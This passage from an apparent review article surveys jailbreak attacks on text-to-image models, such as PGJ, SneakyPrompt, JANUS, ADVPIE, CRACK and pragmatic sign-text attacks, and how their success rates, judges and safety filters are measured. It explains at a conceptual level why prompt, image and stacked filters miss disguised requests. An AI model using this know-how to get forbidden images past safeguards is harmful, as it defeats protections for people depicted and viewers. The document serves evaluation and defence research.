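| PGJ | Required | Reported separately | Not checked | One query |
| SneakyPrompt (preprint) | Required | Forbidden content must survive | Not checked separately | Up to 60 queries |
| JANUS | Required | In the definition, but reported separately | Required | One, four or eight pictures |
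| ADVPIE | A text judge must rate the prompt safe | No target prompt | Required | Three pictures |

Huang and colleagues report PGJ's pass rate and average similarity, but these two averages don't show how many prompts met both conditions. In the cat example, a reader couldn't tell from an 80% pass rate and a good average CLIP score that only 30 prompts produced a cat. Yang and colleagues don't explain in their preprint who or what checks whether the forbidden content survived.

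Ma and colleagues' condition on the wording also means that, on open models, an openly forbidden request that gets past a weak filter could count as a success for JANUS but not for ADVPIE.

A pass rate is uninformative for a model that never refuses, such as an unfiltered SDXL. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses the pass rate only for filters and the average CLIP score for models with safety built in. It also measures how closely an attack's images resemble unfiltered ones, but only for images that got through, so an attack that works on just the ten easiest targets could score very well.

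Two rates may not be comparable even if they share a definition. On DALL·E 3, PGJ's pass rate was 72% in the original comparison, but only 7% of its prompts passed the text filter when Zheng and colleagues reran the attack. The two teams used different target prompts, and OpenAI may have changed its filters between the tests.

### How repeated tries raise a rate

If one try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ tries succeeds is

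$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $K = 8$, this is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%. The same attack can therefore have a success rate of 5% or 34%, depending on whether the researcher generates one picture or eight.

Real rates usually rise more slowly than the formula implies because some prompts work much better than others. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, PGJ succeeded on 5.4% of prompts with one picture and 17.2% with eight, while the formula gives 36% for eight. This is partly because a prompt filter treats the same words the same way every time, so the two-thirds or so of PGJ's prompts that it blocked would have failed however many pictures were allowed. If 5 prompts out of 100 always worked and the other 95 never did, the rate would stay at 5% for any number of pictures. Researchers therefore have to measure the one-picture and eight-picture rates separately, because one can't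 be calculated from the other.

Research on chatbots has the same problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 responses to each prompt, from which a second model picked the most promising, while the older method got only one response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

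They then tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses very random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. In the study that the prompts came from, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, while unaltered prompts sent once reached 31%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is approximate.

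An image generator starts each picture from new noise, so even an unaltered prompt produces a different image each time, and any of those images may pass an image filter. A prompt filter checks the same text each time, so repeating the prompt doesn't improve its chance of passing. Repeating the original request is therefore a strong baseline for judging attacks on image filters, but a weak one for attacks on prompt filters.

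Success rates for search-based attacks are also hard to compare because teams divide by different totals. SneakyPrompt's rate is a share of target prompts, while ADVPIE's is a share of all rounds. If Ma and colleagues had instead counted the starting prompts for which at least one of 20 rounds succeeded, their rates would have been at least as high.

### One attack, three judges

Ma and colleagues also tested Groot, an older automated attack, as a baseline. Its success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was 22.2% with Gemma 3 as the judge, 17.7% with LLaVA Guard and 0.47% with SafeSearch, Google's commercial image classifier. Over the benchmark's 6,600 attempts, the Gemma 3 rate amounts to about 1,470 successes and the SafeSearch rate to about 30.

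Ma and colleagues attribute the low figure to SafeSearch's conservative detection and its narrow range, which is mainly adult content and violence. Their benchmark also covers politics, spam and health, which it defines as content about treating, preventing or diagnosing disease, such as vaccination. A judge that follows this definition could flag a cheerful poster about flu shots that a judge looking for gore would pass.

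The results by category, from Groot's run on Stable Diffusion's commercial service, make it possible to check this explanation:

| Judge | All 11 categories | Violence | Sexual content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 22.6% | 30.0% | 18.5% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA Guard | 18.3% | 22.5% | 34.0% | 1.5% |
| SafeSearch | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0% |

If SafeSearch had agreed with Gemma on violence and sexual content and ignored everything else, Groot's overall rate would have been (30.0 + 18.5)/11, or 4.4%, rather than the actual 0.5%. SafeSearch's narrow range explains much of the gap between its results and Gemma's, but it also flagged far fewer pictures than Gemma in the two categories it is meant to cover, which suggests a stricter threshold or many misses.

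Gemma and LLaVA Guard seem to agree fairly well overall, but LLaVA Guard found almost twice as much sexual content as Gemma and a sixteenth as much self-harm. The top attack for sexual content on this service also depended on the judge. It was ART under Gemma, Groot under LLaVA Guard, and ADVPIE, by a tiny margin, under SafeSearch.

When people rate pictures, whether a picture counts as harmful also depends on the threshold. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a picture that a model generated for the request "stubbed toe nothing gory". On a scale from 0 to 4, 14 of 25 raters gave it a 2, for moderately harmful, and 10 gave it a 3. Nearly all the raters considered the picture harmful if the threshold is 2, but fewer than half did if it is 3.

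The rule for combining annotators' answers matters just as much. Three annotators checked a sample of ADVPIE's results on FLUX. The success rate was 2% if all three had to agree, 11% if a majority had to, and 37% if one was enough. They also had to judge whether each prompt looked harmless, so some of the disagreement may be about the prompts' wording.

Papers sometimes use a second judge to show that their results are robust. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) concludes that its trends stay the same under a second judge, but some rates moved by about 16 points and the order of the filters changed. Under the original judge, a text classifier let through 80% of attacks, while a word list and two image filters let through 94% to 100%. Under the second judge, the text classifier was narrowly the weakest of the four, at 86% against 84% for the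 next weakest, so a developer choosing a filter would reach opposite conclusions about it depending on the judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's mistakes affect a rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful results that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless results that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then, on average,

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha).$$

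Suppose an attack truly works 5% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of harmful pictures and 10% of harmless ones. The measured success rate is then 14%, with 4.5% from harmful pictures and 9.5% from harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the apparent successes are false alarms. False alarms inflate the measured rate most when a filter works well, because nearly all the pictures are then harmless.

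Using the same judge for every attack doesn't remove this problem, because $t$ and $f$ can differ between attacks. Perception-guided attacks probably make it worse because they produce many borderline images, such as a red liquid that might pass for blood. An attack that uses nonsense words may instead produce irrelevant pictures that any judge can reject.

The available judges are also better at some kinds of content than others. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 pictures using the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most unsafe pictures and raises few false alarms. The average score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures, but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Classifiers trained only on real photographs, including the widely used NudeNet, did worse on generated pictures. For similar reasons, *Reason2Attack*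 dropped the usual classifiers and had a vision-language model assess each picture from several perspectives and take a vote.

### When the guide is also the grader

ADVPIE uses Gemma 3 both to judge pictures during the search and to grade the result, so a false alarm can be counted as a successful attack. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures, and a search looks at 60 pictures from a model that never draws anything harmful. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.98^{60}$, or about 70%. If the same judge then grades that picture, it will repeat the mistake. A second judge with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would confirm only 2% of these false alarms.

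If ADVPIE had mainly learned to exploit Gemma's mistakes, its lead over other attacks should shrink under a different judge. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it beat ART by 13 points under Gemma and 11 under LLaVA Guard. On FLUX, the lead was 15 points under Gemma and 18 under LLaVA Guard. Human annotators also put ADVPIE ahead on FLUX, with 11% against 5.5% by majority vote. These results give little sign that the shared judge created the lead. The absolute success rates are much less certain, because the two models counted 50% to 59% of ADVPIE's attempts on FLUX as successful, compared with the annotators' 11%.

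### Two identical pictures

All of these measures assume that a picture is either harmful or not. Suppose two users receive identical pictures of a red pool on a tiled floor, but one asked for paint and the other for blood. It is unclear whether only one of the pictures is harmful.

When the harm comes from looking at the picture, both copies are equally harmful, even though only one user wanted gore. Anyone who comes across either copy sees the same picture, without the prompt. Whether it disturbs them depends on whether the pool looks like blood or paint, and it looks the same in both copies.

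The prompt can still be evidence about the user. A service might reasonably warn someone who asked for blood but not someone who asked for paint. But that is a judgement about the user's conduct, and it doesn't change how the picture affects the people who see it.

An image filter checks only the picture, so it has to treat identical pictures alike whether the prompt asked for blood or paint, even if this means blocking an innocent request for paint. A filter that also checks the prompt could allow the request for paint and block the one for blood. But then anyone could get the picture by calling the blood paint, which is the weakness PGJ exploits.

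Under ADVPIE's measure, if the judge rates the picture harmful, the request for paint counts as a success, while the request for blood fails because the prompt is openly harmful. This is consistent, because the measure tests whether harmless wording can lead to a harmful picture. A problem arises only if the judge receives the prompt along with the picture. The word "paint" might then lower the harm rating and make a perception-guided attack look less successful than it was. Researchers could test for this by giving the judge the same picture with each prompt in turn.

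### Harms of appearance and harms of context

A person can identify gore or nudity by looking at the picture. Other harms depend on facts outside the picture, such as whether the person shown is real, whether they consented or whether the act is illegal, so two identical pictures can differ in harm. For example, a picture of a man at a crime scene might show an invented person, or it might falsely place a real man there.

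Many cases involve both kinds of harm. Qu and colleagues recall that sexually explicit generated pictures of Taylor Swift spread widely online in January 2024. These pictures were especially harmful because they showed a real person who hadn't agreed to them, but a nudity detector would give the same score to a similar picture of a woman who doesn't exist.

*PC²* (2026), which studies politically controversial pictures, counts an attack as successful only if the service returns a picture, the picture keeps the political meaning of the request, and a human annotator recognises the intended public figure. The identity check works because annotators know what famous politicians look like, but they would need a photograph for comparison if the target were a private individual.

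Raters seem to agree more about appearance than about context. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found less disagreement over sexual and violent pictures than over pictures that reflect social bias. A diverse group of raters flagged the latter, while experts considered them safe. The picture of the stubbed toe divided raters, but 24 of the 25 were within one point of each other. For a picture of "a person with schizophrenia" from the same dataset, ratings ran from 1 to 4. Both pictures were chosen to illustrate disagreement, so they aren't typical.

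The distinction is not always clear. Experts considered unsafe some violent pictures that the diverse raters accepted, and a hateful symbol is recognizable only to someone who knows what it means. Judgements of harm also vary between groups. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), average ratings on the same scale from 0 to 4 ranged from 0.77 to 1.2 across ethnic groups, while the averages for age groups were almost identical.

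Two of PGJ's five categories, privacy and discrimination, depend heavily on context that an image may not show. One privacy target is a person secretly filming someone through a window. This is an invasion of privacy because the person being filmed hasn't agreed, but the picture can't show that, and a film crew shooting a thriller could look the same. The people in the picture also don't exist, so generating it invades nobody's privacy. A shopkeeper turning a customer away because of religious clothing may look like any shopkeeper talking to a customer, although some other forms of discrimination, such as bullying, are easier to see.

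PGJ's principle is very easy to satisfy when the forbidden part of a prompt isn't visible in the picture, because a harmless sentence can then produce the same picture. PGJ's high pass rates for privacy and discrimination are therefore unsurprising. This problem doesn't show up in the similarity scores. On DALL·E 3, they were higher for privacy (0.374) and discrimination (0.390) than for sexual content (0.352), presumably because they reflect the people and the setting.

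Counting only sexual content and violence, the categories that depend most on appearance, lowers PGJ's average pass rate from 83.6% to 69.3% on DALL·E 3 and from 90.5% to 77.5% on DALL·E 2. The drop is small or absent on the other four models.

A service may still have good reasons to ban pictures of discrimination, since they can insult or intimidate people even when they show no real people. But this requires viewers to recognize the discrimination. If raters who see only the picture don't notice any, the attack has produced an ordinary picture of a shop.

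### What a sound evaluation needs

Researchers first need to know what happens without an attack. Many use the I2P prompt set, but only 44% of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled from it for their study of metaphors explicitly contained sensitive content. Submitting the unmodified prompts too, as Mou and colleagues did when they reran PGJ, shows how much the rewriting adds.

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Editing Step by Step* (2024) is stricter and keeps only the 150 requests that the models refused, so the baseline success rate is zero by construction. The resulting rates apply only to refused requests and can't be compared with rates on a set that also includes requests the model accepts. If a model's refusals vary from run to run, some of the requests would succeed on a second try without any attack, so even this baseline needs to be checked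 by rerunning the original requests.

The prompts must also ask for something actually forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about politics from the chatbot comparison and found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

A paper should give the attack and the baseline the same number of tries, and report the success rate for a single try as well as for several. For attacks that search, it should also report the number of queries the search used.

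The judge should have had no part in the search, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target model and each attack. A single accuracy figure isn't enough. In one of their examples, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both fail half the time, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

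Human ratings are most useful when the question is narrow. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) studies attacks that make a model draw harmful text inside a picture. GPT-4o reads the text and decides whether it matches the original intent, and it agreed with the majority of three volunteers 92.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85. For *UnsafeBench*, three of the researchers labelled almost 13,000 pictures as safe, unsafe or unusable according to OpenAI's written policy, and a similar measure of their agreement was 0.47. When people disagree that much, a judge model's agreement with any one of them is weak evidence of its quality.

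Clear guidelines can help raters agree. *PC²* had its five annotators rate 40 practice pictures and discuss them before agreeing on two criteria. The annotators then divided the real pictures among themselves, so each picture got only one rating and the results can't show how often they would have disagreed. When harm depends on context, raters also need the relevant facts along with the picture, such as a reference photograph or whether the person consented.

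## Which safety filters fail, and why

Researchers have got forbidden images past every type of filter, but how often they succeed and why varies. The broadest early comparison is a 2023 preprint by Yang and colleagues, who ran SneakyPrompt against six filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and against DALL·E 2's undisclosed filter. In *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran SneakyPrompt against what appear to be four of the same filters, counting a success only if a separate classifier also flagged the image as unsafe.

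| Filter | What it checks | Passed, 2023 | Passed on reuse, 2023 | Queries, 2023 | Passed with an unsafe picture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 100% | 100% | 2.3 | 52–64% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 78.8% | 100% | 19.7 | 61–84% |
| Image classifier | Picture | 100% | 72% | 17.2 | 86–94% |
| Image classifier built on CLIP | Picture | 100% | 70% | 22.3 | 61–80% |
| Cat and dog classifier | Picture | 99.4% | 59% | 17.3 | Not tested |
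| Stable Diffusion's original filter | Picture against a list of concepts | 100% | 69% | 9.5 | Switched on in every test |
| DALL·E 2 | Undisclosed | 57.2% | 100% | 24.5 | Not tested |

The ranges in the last column cover three sets of prompts. They are lower than the 2023 figures, except at the top of the text classifier's range. The drop is largest for the word list, which SneakyPrompt bypassed every time in 2023. Some of those successes might therefore not have counted as successes under a separate classifier, although the 2026 tests also used different prompts and kept the original filter running behind the word list.

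SneakyPrompt's 100% success against the word list is also less impressive than it looks. According to the pseudocode, the attack decides which words to replace by checking the target prompt against the same list the filter uses, so it can always remove every listed word. The attack also used the text classifier from the test to find the words that most raised the classifier's score, but it still failed against that classifier about a fifth of the time.

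### Prompt filters

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* has newer figures for four filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how many of the paper's openly risky prompts, used without any attack, still produced a risky picture in at least one of two tries. Q16 is an image classifier for offensive content in general.

| Filter | Explicit sexual content | Bloody content | Company logos | All 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
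| None | 98% | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Word list | 2% | 12% | 2% | 12% |
| Text classifier | 1% | 26% | 63% | 17% |
| Image classifier built on CLIP | 17% | 67% | 74% | 66% |
| Q16 | 83% | 18% | 72% | 51% |
| All four | 0% | 11% | 2% | 9% |

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* concludes that risks are easier to spot in prompts than in pictures, but its comparison favours the prompt filters, especially the word list. The researchers built the list from the most frequent risky words in the same prompts they tested it on, plus the names of every logo, cartoon character and politician that appeared there. They had also used a language model to rewrite the prompts so that the risk was clear. Real users don't edit their prompts this way, and attackers edit theirs to hide the risk.

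The word list and the text classifier failed against different attacks. MMA-Diffusion builds strings that a text encoder gives a similar embedding to the forbidden prompt. These strings often got past the word list because they contain no listed words, but MMA-Diffusion did worst of the five attacks against the text classifier because the embeddings still carry the forbidden meaning. Attacks that use a language model to write ordinary sentences, especially the metaphor attack, did better against the classifier.

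Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in MMA-Diffusion with a newer text classifier. The classifier let through 8% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, about a third of those from PGJ and SneakyPrompt, and 94% of those from JANUS. A filter that resists older attacks may therefore do badly against one like JANUS, which learns from the filter's decisions.

The text classifier in SneakyPrompt's test was trained on Reddit posts, which are written differently from descriptions of pictures. A general-purpose language model is trained on far more kinds of text, and GPT-4o caught more than half of PGJ's prompts. But it still has to judge a picture before it has been generated.

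Getting past a commercial filter doesn't always take an automated search. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) tested plain-language rewording on several recent systems, with no optimisation and no access to the model. The highest success rate across the models and techniques was 74.47%, which shows what an unskilled user can sometimes achieve rather than the usual result.

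Filters can also be much stricter about some kinds of content than others. *Multimodal Prompt Decoupling Attack on the Safety Filters in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compares an attack that submits a picture along with the prompt to one that uses only rewritten text. On Midjourney, a commercial service, the text-only version passed 82% of the time for violent content and 43% for sexual content. Adding the picture raised the rates to 92% and 83%, which removed much of the extra strictness about sexual content.

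Developers also seem to put more effort into suppressing sexual content than gore when they train the generators. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the open model PixArt produced explicit sexual content for 21% of the prompts meant to elicit it, and bloody content for 91% of the prompts meant to elicit that.

### Why a prompt keeps working

In SneakyPrompt's test, every prompt that had passed a prompt filter passed it again when reused, because the filter receives the same text. Filters that check the image let through only about 70% of reused prompts, and the cat and dog classifier let through 59%, because the generator produces a different image each time.

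Suppose a service bans dogs and checks only the finished picture. The same attack prompt might produce a dog seen from behind, which passes, and then a dog facing the viewer, which the filter blocks. A prompt filter would either pass or block the prompt both times, so once a prompt passed, the attacker could share it with thousands of people and it would keep passing until the service changed the filter.

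A reuse rate of 70% offers little protection if the attacker can resubmit the prompt. If each prompt has a 70% chance of passing on each try, the chance of at least one pass in three tries is 97%. Retrying would help less if some prompts nearly always passed and others rarely did. Yang and colleagues report only the average, so their result doesn't show how much retrying helps.

Even when every reused prompt passed the filter again, the images matched the target less closely than on first use, as also happened on DALL·E 2. With the word-list filter, their distance from the target set rose from 104 on first use to 135 on reuse.

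Wen and colleagues' own attack shows a similar pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When its successful prompts were reused, 95% to 99.6% worked again if the added filter checked text, and 62% to 89% if it checked pictures. On DALL·E 3, only 22% to 25% worked again. In 2023, DALL·E 2 had let every reused prompt through. Yang and colleagues reported that the pictures still had forbidden content, but didn't say how they checked. The low rate on DALL·E 3 suggests that success there depends heavily on something that varies from run to run, either the picture or a check on it.

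### Are larger filters more robust?

Yang and colleagues concluded that a filter's robustness rises with its number of parameters, on every measure they used. The evidence is four trained filters:

| Trained filter | Parameters | Passed | Passed on reuse | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier built on CLIP | 0.2 million | 100% | 70% | 22.3 |
| Cat and dog classifier | 2.2 million | 99.4% | 59% | 17.3 |
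| Image classifier | 2.3 million | 100% | 72% | 17.2 |
| Text classifier | 67 million | 78.8% | 100% | 19.7 |

The largest filter blocked the most prompts, and the images that got past it were the furthest from the target. But the smallest filter took the most queries to bypass, and the largest was the weakest against reused prompts. The largest is also the only one of the four that takes text as input, so the effect of its size can't be separated from the effect of its type.

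The parameter counts are also misleading. The smallest filter's count covers only a small network that works on CLIP embeddings. It leaves out CLIP itself, which has hundreds of millions of parameters and must process every picture first. Yang and colleagues list Stable Diffusion's original filter as having no parameters, although it also depends on CLIP.

It is fairer to compare filters of the same type. The newer text classifier in Zheng and colleagues' experiments and the older one in SneakyPrompt's test both build on DistilBERT, a small language model, so they should be about the same size. SneakyPrompt got 79% of its prompts past the older classifier and 34% past the newer one. The target prompts differed, but such a large gap between filters of similar size suggests that training matters a great deal.

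*T2I-RiskyPrompt* compares vision-language models of different sizes from the same families. The researchers gave each model a general definition of a kind of risk and asked whether a picture matched it. In the Qwen family, the 3-billion-parameter model recognised 71% of risky pictures, the 7-billion model recognised 59%, and the 32-billion model recognised 73%. In the InternVL family, the rate rose with size, from 65% to 68% to 76%.

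Better instructions helped more than a larger model did. When the researchers replaced the general definition with a description of the risky details to look for, the smallest Qwen model went from 71% to 92% and did better than the largest. A live filter couldn't match this directly, because the descriptions came from human notes on the pictures each prompt produces. The test also seems to have used only risky pictures, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each model would have blocked.

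Yang and colleagues also claim that filters combining text and images are better than filters using only one of them. They cite the original Stable Diffusion filter, which combines both and was harder to beat than the word list. But SneakyPrompt needed only 9.5 queries to beat that filter, compared with at least 17 for each image-only filter.

### What an image filter overlooks

An image filter checks the finished picture, but it still passes some pictures that most people would call harmful. The simplest reason is that a classifier gives each picture a score, and the service blocks only pictures that reach a chosen threshold. If the threshold for "dog" is 0.5, a picture of a dog half hidden by a curtain might score 0.45 and pass, even though anyone looking at it would see the dog.

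SneakyPrompt's results cluster near the cut-off. Yang and colleagues rescaled each filter's scores so that anything above 0.5 counts as forbidden, and compared the averages for target prompts and attack prompts:

| Filter | Target prompts | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's original filter | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Image classifier | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Image classifier built on CLIP | 0.89 | 0.47 |
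| Text classifier | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The attack prompts average only a little below 0.5 because nothing in the search favors a lower score once a prompt passes and the picture matches. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would probably have caught many of these prompts, but it would also block more ordinary pictures, and a new search could target scores below 0.4. Even openly forbidden prompts averaged 0.55 on the original filter, only slightly above the cut-off, which fits the finding that it blocked only 63% of them.

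Second, a classifier recognises only what its developers trained it to find. In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* results, the image classifier built on CLIP cut explicit sexual content from 98% to 17%, but bloody content only from 68% to 67%. Q16 did nearly the reverse. Neither had much effect on logos, which no one had trained them to detect. Either filter could therefore seem excellent or useless to a developer who tested only one kind of content.

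Training data also limits how well a filter detects the category it was trained on. Qu and colleagues attribute many classifiers' weaker performance on generated images to differences from photographs in image quality, style and layout. A filter trained to recognise dogs in photographs may miss a dog in a watercolour, a style any user can request from a generator.

When an attack fails, it can be hard to tell whether a filter blocked an unsafe picture or the generator never made one. Zheng and colleagues found that on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, about 14% of the PGJ and SneakyPrompt prompts that had passed the text filter produced an unsafe picture that also passed the image filter on the first try. The image filter, Stable Diffusion's original one from 2022, didn't necessarily stop the other 86%, because many of those prompts may have produced harmless pictures.

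### Harmless picture, harmless words

Sometimes each part of a picture is acceptable but the combination is harmful. Suppose a service bans any reference to dogs. A small wooden hut and the name "Rex" are each allowed, but a hut with "Rex" painted over the door is a kennel. Neither a filter that checks for dogs nor one that checks for banned words would catch it.

Liu, Lai and colleagues tested this with real harms in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (2024, published at ACL 2025). "Pragmatic" is the linguists' term for meaning that depends on context. The researchers had GPT-4 write prompts that each asked for a scene containing a sign with some words on it. They removed any prompt whose scene or words were unsafe alone and kept 1,400, covering hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography. A typical case is an ordinary picture of a person from some group, with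 a short remark that turns it into an insult.

All nine models tested produced unsafe combinations, at rates from 7.4% to 69.1%. DALL·E 3's rate was 68.2%, but this counts only the 77% of pictures that OpenAI's safeguards let through. As a share of all prompts, it is about 52%. The least affected model was a version of Stable Diffusion with added safety guidance, and the researchers attribute its low rate mainly to bad spelling. It got part of the requested wording right only 3% of the time, compared with 50% for DALL·E 3. Improving how models render text, which developers have good reason to do, therefore makes this problem worse.

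Liu and colleagues also measured how well existing filters detect such prompts. For each unsafe prompt they made four safe ones by removing or replacing either the scene or the words, so a filter that approved everything would be right 80% of the time. These were the results across the four kinds of harm:

| Prompt filter | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | 80% |
| Word lists from two commercial services | 79.1–79.8% |
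| Comparison of embeddings with banned topics | 78.9–79.5% |
| Vicuna 7B, an open language model | 78.0–79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.8–77.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 76.8–80.3% |

No filter beat the first row by more than 0.3 points. A filter could score about 80% while wrongly blocking as many safe prompts as the unsafe ones it caught, which would be little help to a service. More elaborate instructions didn't solve the problem. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step, was right at most 71% of the time, though this is comparable to the 80% figure only if that test had the same mix of prompts.

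The filters that check finished pictures did slightly better. For hate speech, Q16 was right about 65% of the time, while approving every picture would have been right 60% of the time. For physical harm, where more than half the pictures were unsafe, Q16 was right 61% of the time, while blocking every picture would have been right 57.5% of the time.

These figures slightly understate the image filters' performance, because the filters were scored against GPT-4o's labels, which matched human labels on only 74% of a sample. A filter that judged every picture exactly as people do would have scored only about 74%. The conclusion still holds for the filters that did no better than approving everything.

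The prompts also worked on online services in 2024. Liu and colleagues submitted 44 hate-speech prompts to each of three services and requested two pictures per prompt. Midjourney rejected none of the prompts, Gen-2 rejected 4.5%, and Leonardo.AI rejected 11.4%. Between 24% and 40% of the returned pictures were unsafe.

To catch these cases, a filter has to read the lettering, recognise the scene and work out what one implies about the other. Running separate text and image filters isn't enough, because both can classify their own part correctly and still pass the picture.

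### Stacked filters

Most services use several filters, and an attack prompt has to get past all of them. Wen and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. They treat each prompt as a point in a space where similar prompts lie close together, and each filter as a boundary between the points it accepts and those it blocks. Let $F_k(p)$ be 1 if filter number $k$ blocks prompt $p$ and 0 if it lets it pass. The region that filter accepts is

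$$A_k = \{\,p : F_k(p) = 0\,\}.$$

With $K$ filters, a successful prompt has to lie in the overlap of all these regions and still produce a picture similar to the one from the target prompt $p_t$:

$$E = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_K \cap \{\,p : \mathrm{Sim}(M(p), M(p_t)) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the lowest similarity that counts as a match.

Adding a filter can only shrink $E$ or leave it unchanged. It can also make the search harder if the changes that get a prompt past one filter make another more likely to block it. Suppose a score from 0 to 10 measures how strangely a prompt spells "dog". The first filter recognises the word and blocks prompts that score 4 or below. The second blocks gibberish, which it defines as a score of 6 or above. Only prompts between 4 and 6 pass both. If the generator stops drawing a dog above 5, the attacker needs a prompt that scores between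 4 and 5. If the service lowered the second filter's limit to 4, no prompt would pass both filters, but the service might also reject unusual surnames.

In a space with many dimensions, the slopes of the filters' scores show whether they conflict. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the scores, with a block at 0 or above. A small step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction $-\nabla f_1$, which lowers the first score fastest, changes the second by about

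$$-\epsilon\,(\nabla f_1 \cdot \nabla f_2).$$

If the two slopes point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, so the change is positive and the second filter comes closer to blocking the prompt. In the spelling example, the slopes are −1 and 1, so lowering one filter's score by a point raises the other's by the same amount.

In the experiments, the best rewording depended on the filter. One kind succeeded 71% of the time against a word list but 56% against an image classifier, while another succeeded about 61% of the time against both. These results don't establish the stronger claim that a change which lowers one filter's score raises another's. Testing that would require tracking both scores as the same prompt changes.

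The formalism also treats a prompt as either accepted or blocked. This isn't quite right for an image filter, because the same prompt can produce one image that passes and another that is blocked. The boundary of $A_k$ is more like a band in which the chance of passing falls gradually.

### How much protection a stack adds

Wen and colleagues generated 10,000 random rewordings of sexual prompts and counted how many passed the filters and still produced a matching picture. With a text filter, 12.3% did. Adding an image filter reduced this to 2.7%, and adding a combined filter reduced it to 0.4%.

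The share of attacks that passes every filter can't be larger than the share that passes the strictest one. Wen and colleagues expect it to approach the product of each filter's separate pass rate, which would fall exponentially as filters are added. Their three figures are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because Wen and colleagues don't report how the second and third filters did alone.

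The *T2I-RiskyPrompt* results suggest that, at least for unaltered prompts, different filters often miss the same prompts. If the four filters tested had worked independently, about 1.4% of the prompts would have produced a risky picture with all four in place, but 9% did. The word list alone reduced the figure to 12%, so adding the other three filters cut the remainder by only a quarter. For political figures, the rate was 17.7% with all four filters and 17.8% with the word list alone.

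A pass rate of 0.4% still lets through one attempt in 250, and SneakyPrompt's brute-force version made over 1,000 queries per prompt. A directed search needs far fewer queries. Wen and colleagues reported a success rate of up to 99.63% for theirs, CRACK, with an average of six queries.

That figure needs unpacking. It is a reuse rate, so it covers only prompts that had already succeeded once. The model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from August 2022 and was about four years old when the paper appeared. The stack consisted of one text classifier and the model's original filter, and the prompts covered many kinds of harm, most of which the original filter doesn't check for. For those prompts the text classifier was close to being the only filter. These are the ranges across three sets of prompts:

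| System | First use | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original filter and text classifier | 90–94% | 96–99.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original filter and a combined classifier | 76–83% | 66–89% |
| DALL·E 3 | 39–49% | 22–25% |

The lowest first-use figure in the second row is 76% in the paper's table and 66% in its text. The reuse rates for sexual prompts in the first row are also surprisingly high, at 96%, given that the original filter looks for sexual content and checks a new picture each time. When Yang and colleagues reused their own prompts against that filter alone, only 69% passed.

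The last row is the most relevant to a current service, but it is hard to compare with other work. Wen and colleagues found that SneakyPrompt and PGJ succeeded on DALL·E 3 between 20% and 26% of the time. Zheng and colleagues measured only 0.7% and 2.1%, even with eight pictures per prompt, and only 6% to 13% of prompts from each of their six attacks passed the text check. The two teams used different prompts and different judges. CRACK beat the older attacks under the same conditions by at least 13 percentage points on each set of prompts, but it might have a much lower success rate in Zheng and colleagues' test.

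## Safeguards that inspect the picture, in research and in products

A perception-guided attack disguises the wording of a request, but the forbidden content still has to be visible in the picture for the attack to succeed. An image filter, which examines the finished picture, should so be able to catch what a prompt filter misses. Suppose a service bans dogs, and a user asks for a large white mop on a porch. An image filter that recognises dogs as well as people do will block the picture if it looks like a sleeping Komondor and pass it if it looks like a mop. A prompt filter has to treat both cases alike because the prompt is the same.

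The argument holds only if the filter's verdicts match what people see, and if the service can afford its mistakes.

### How much an image filter catches

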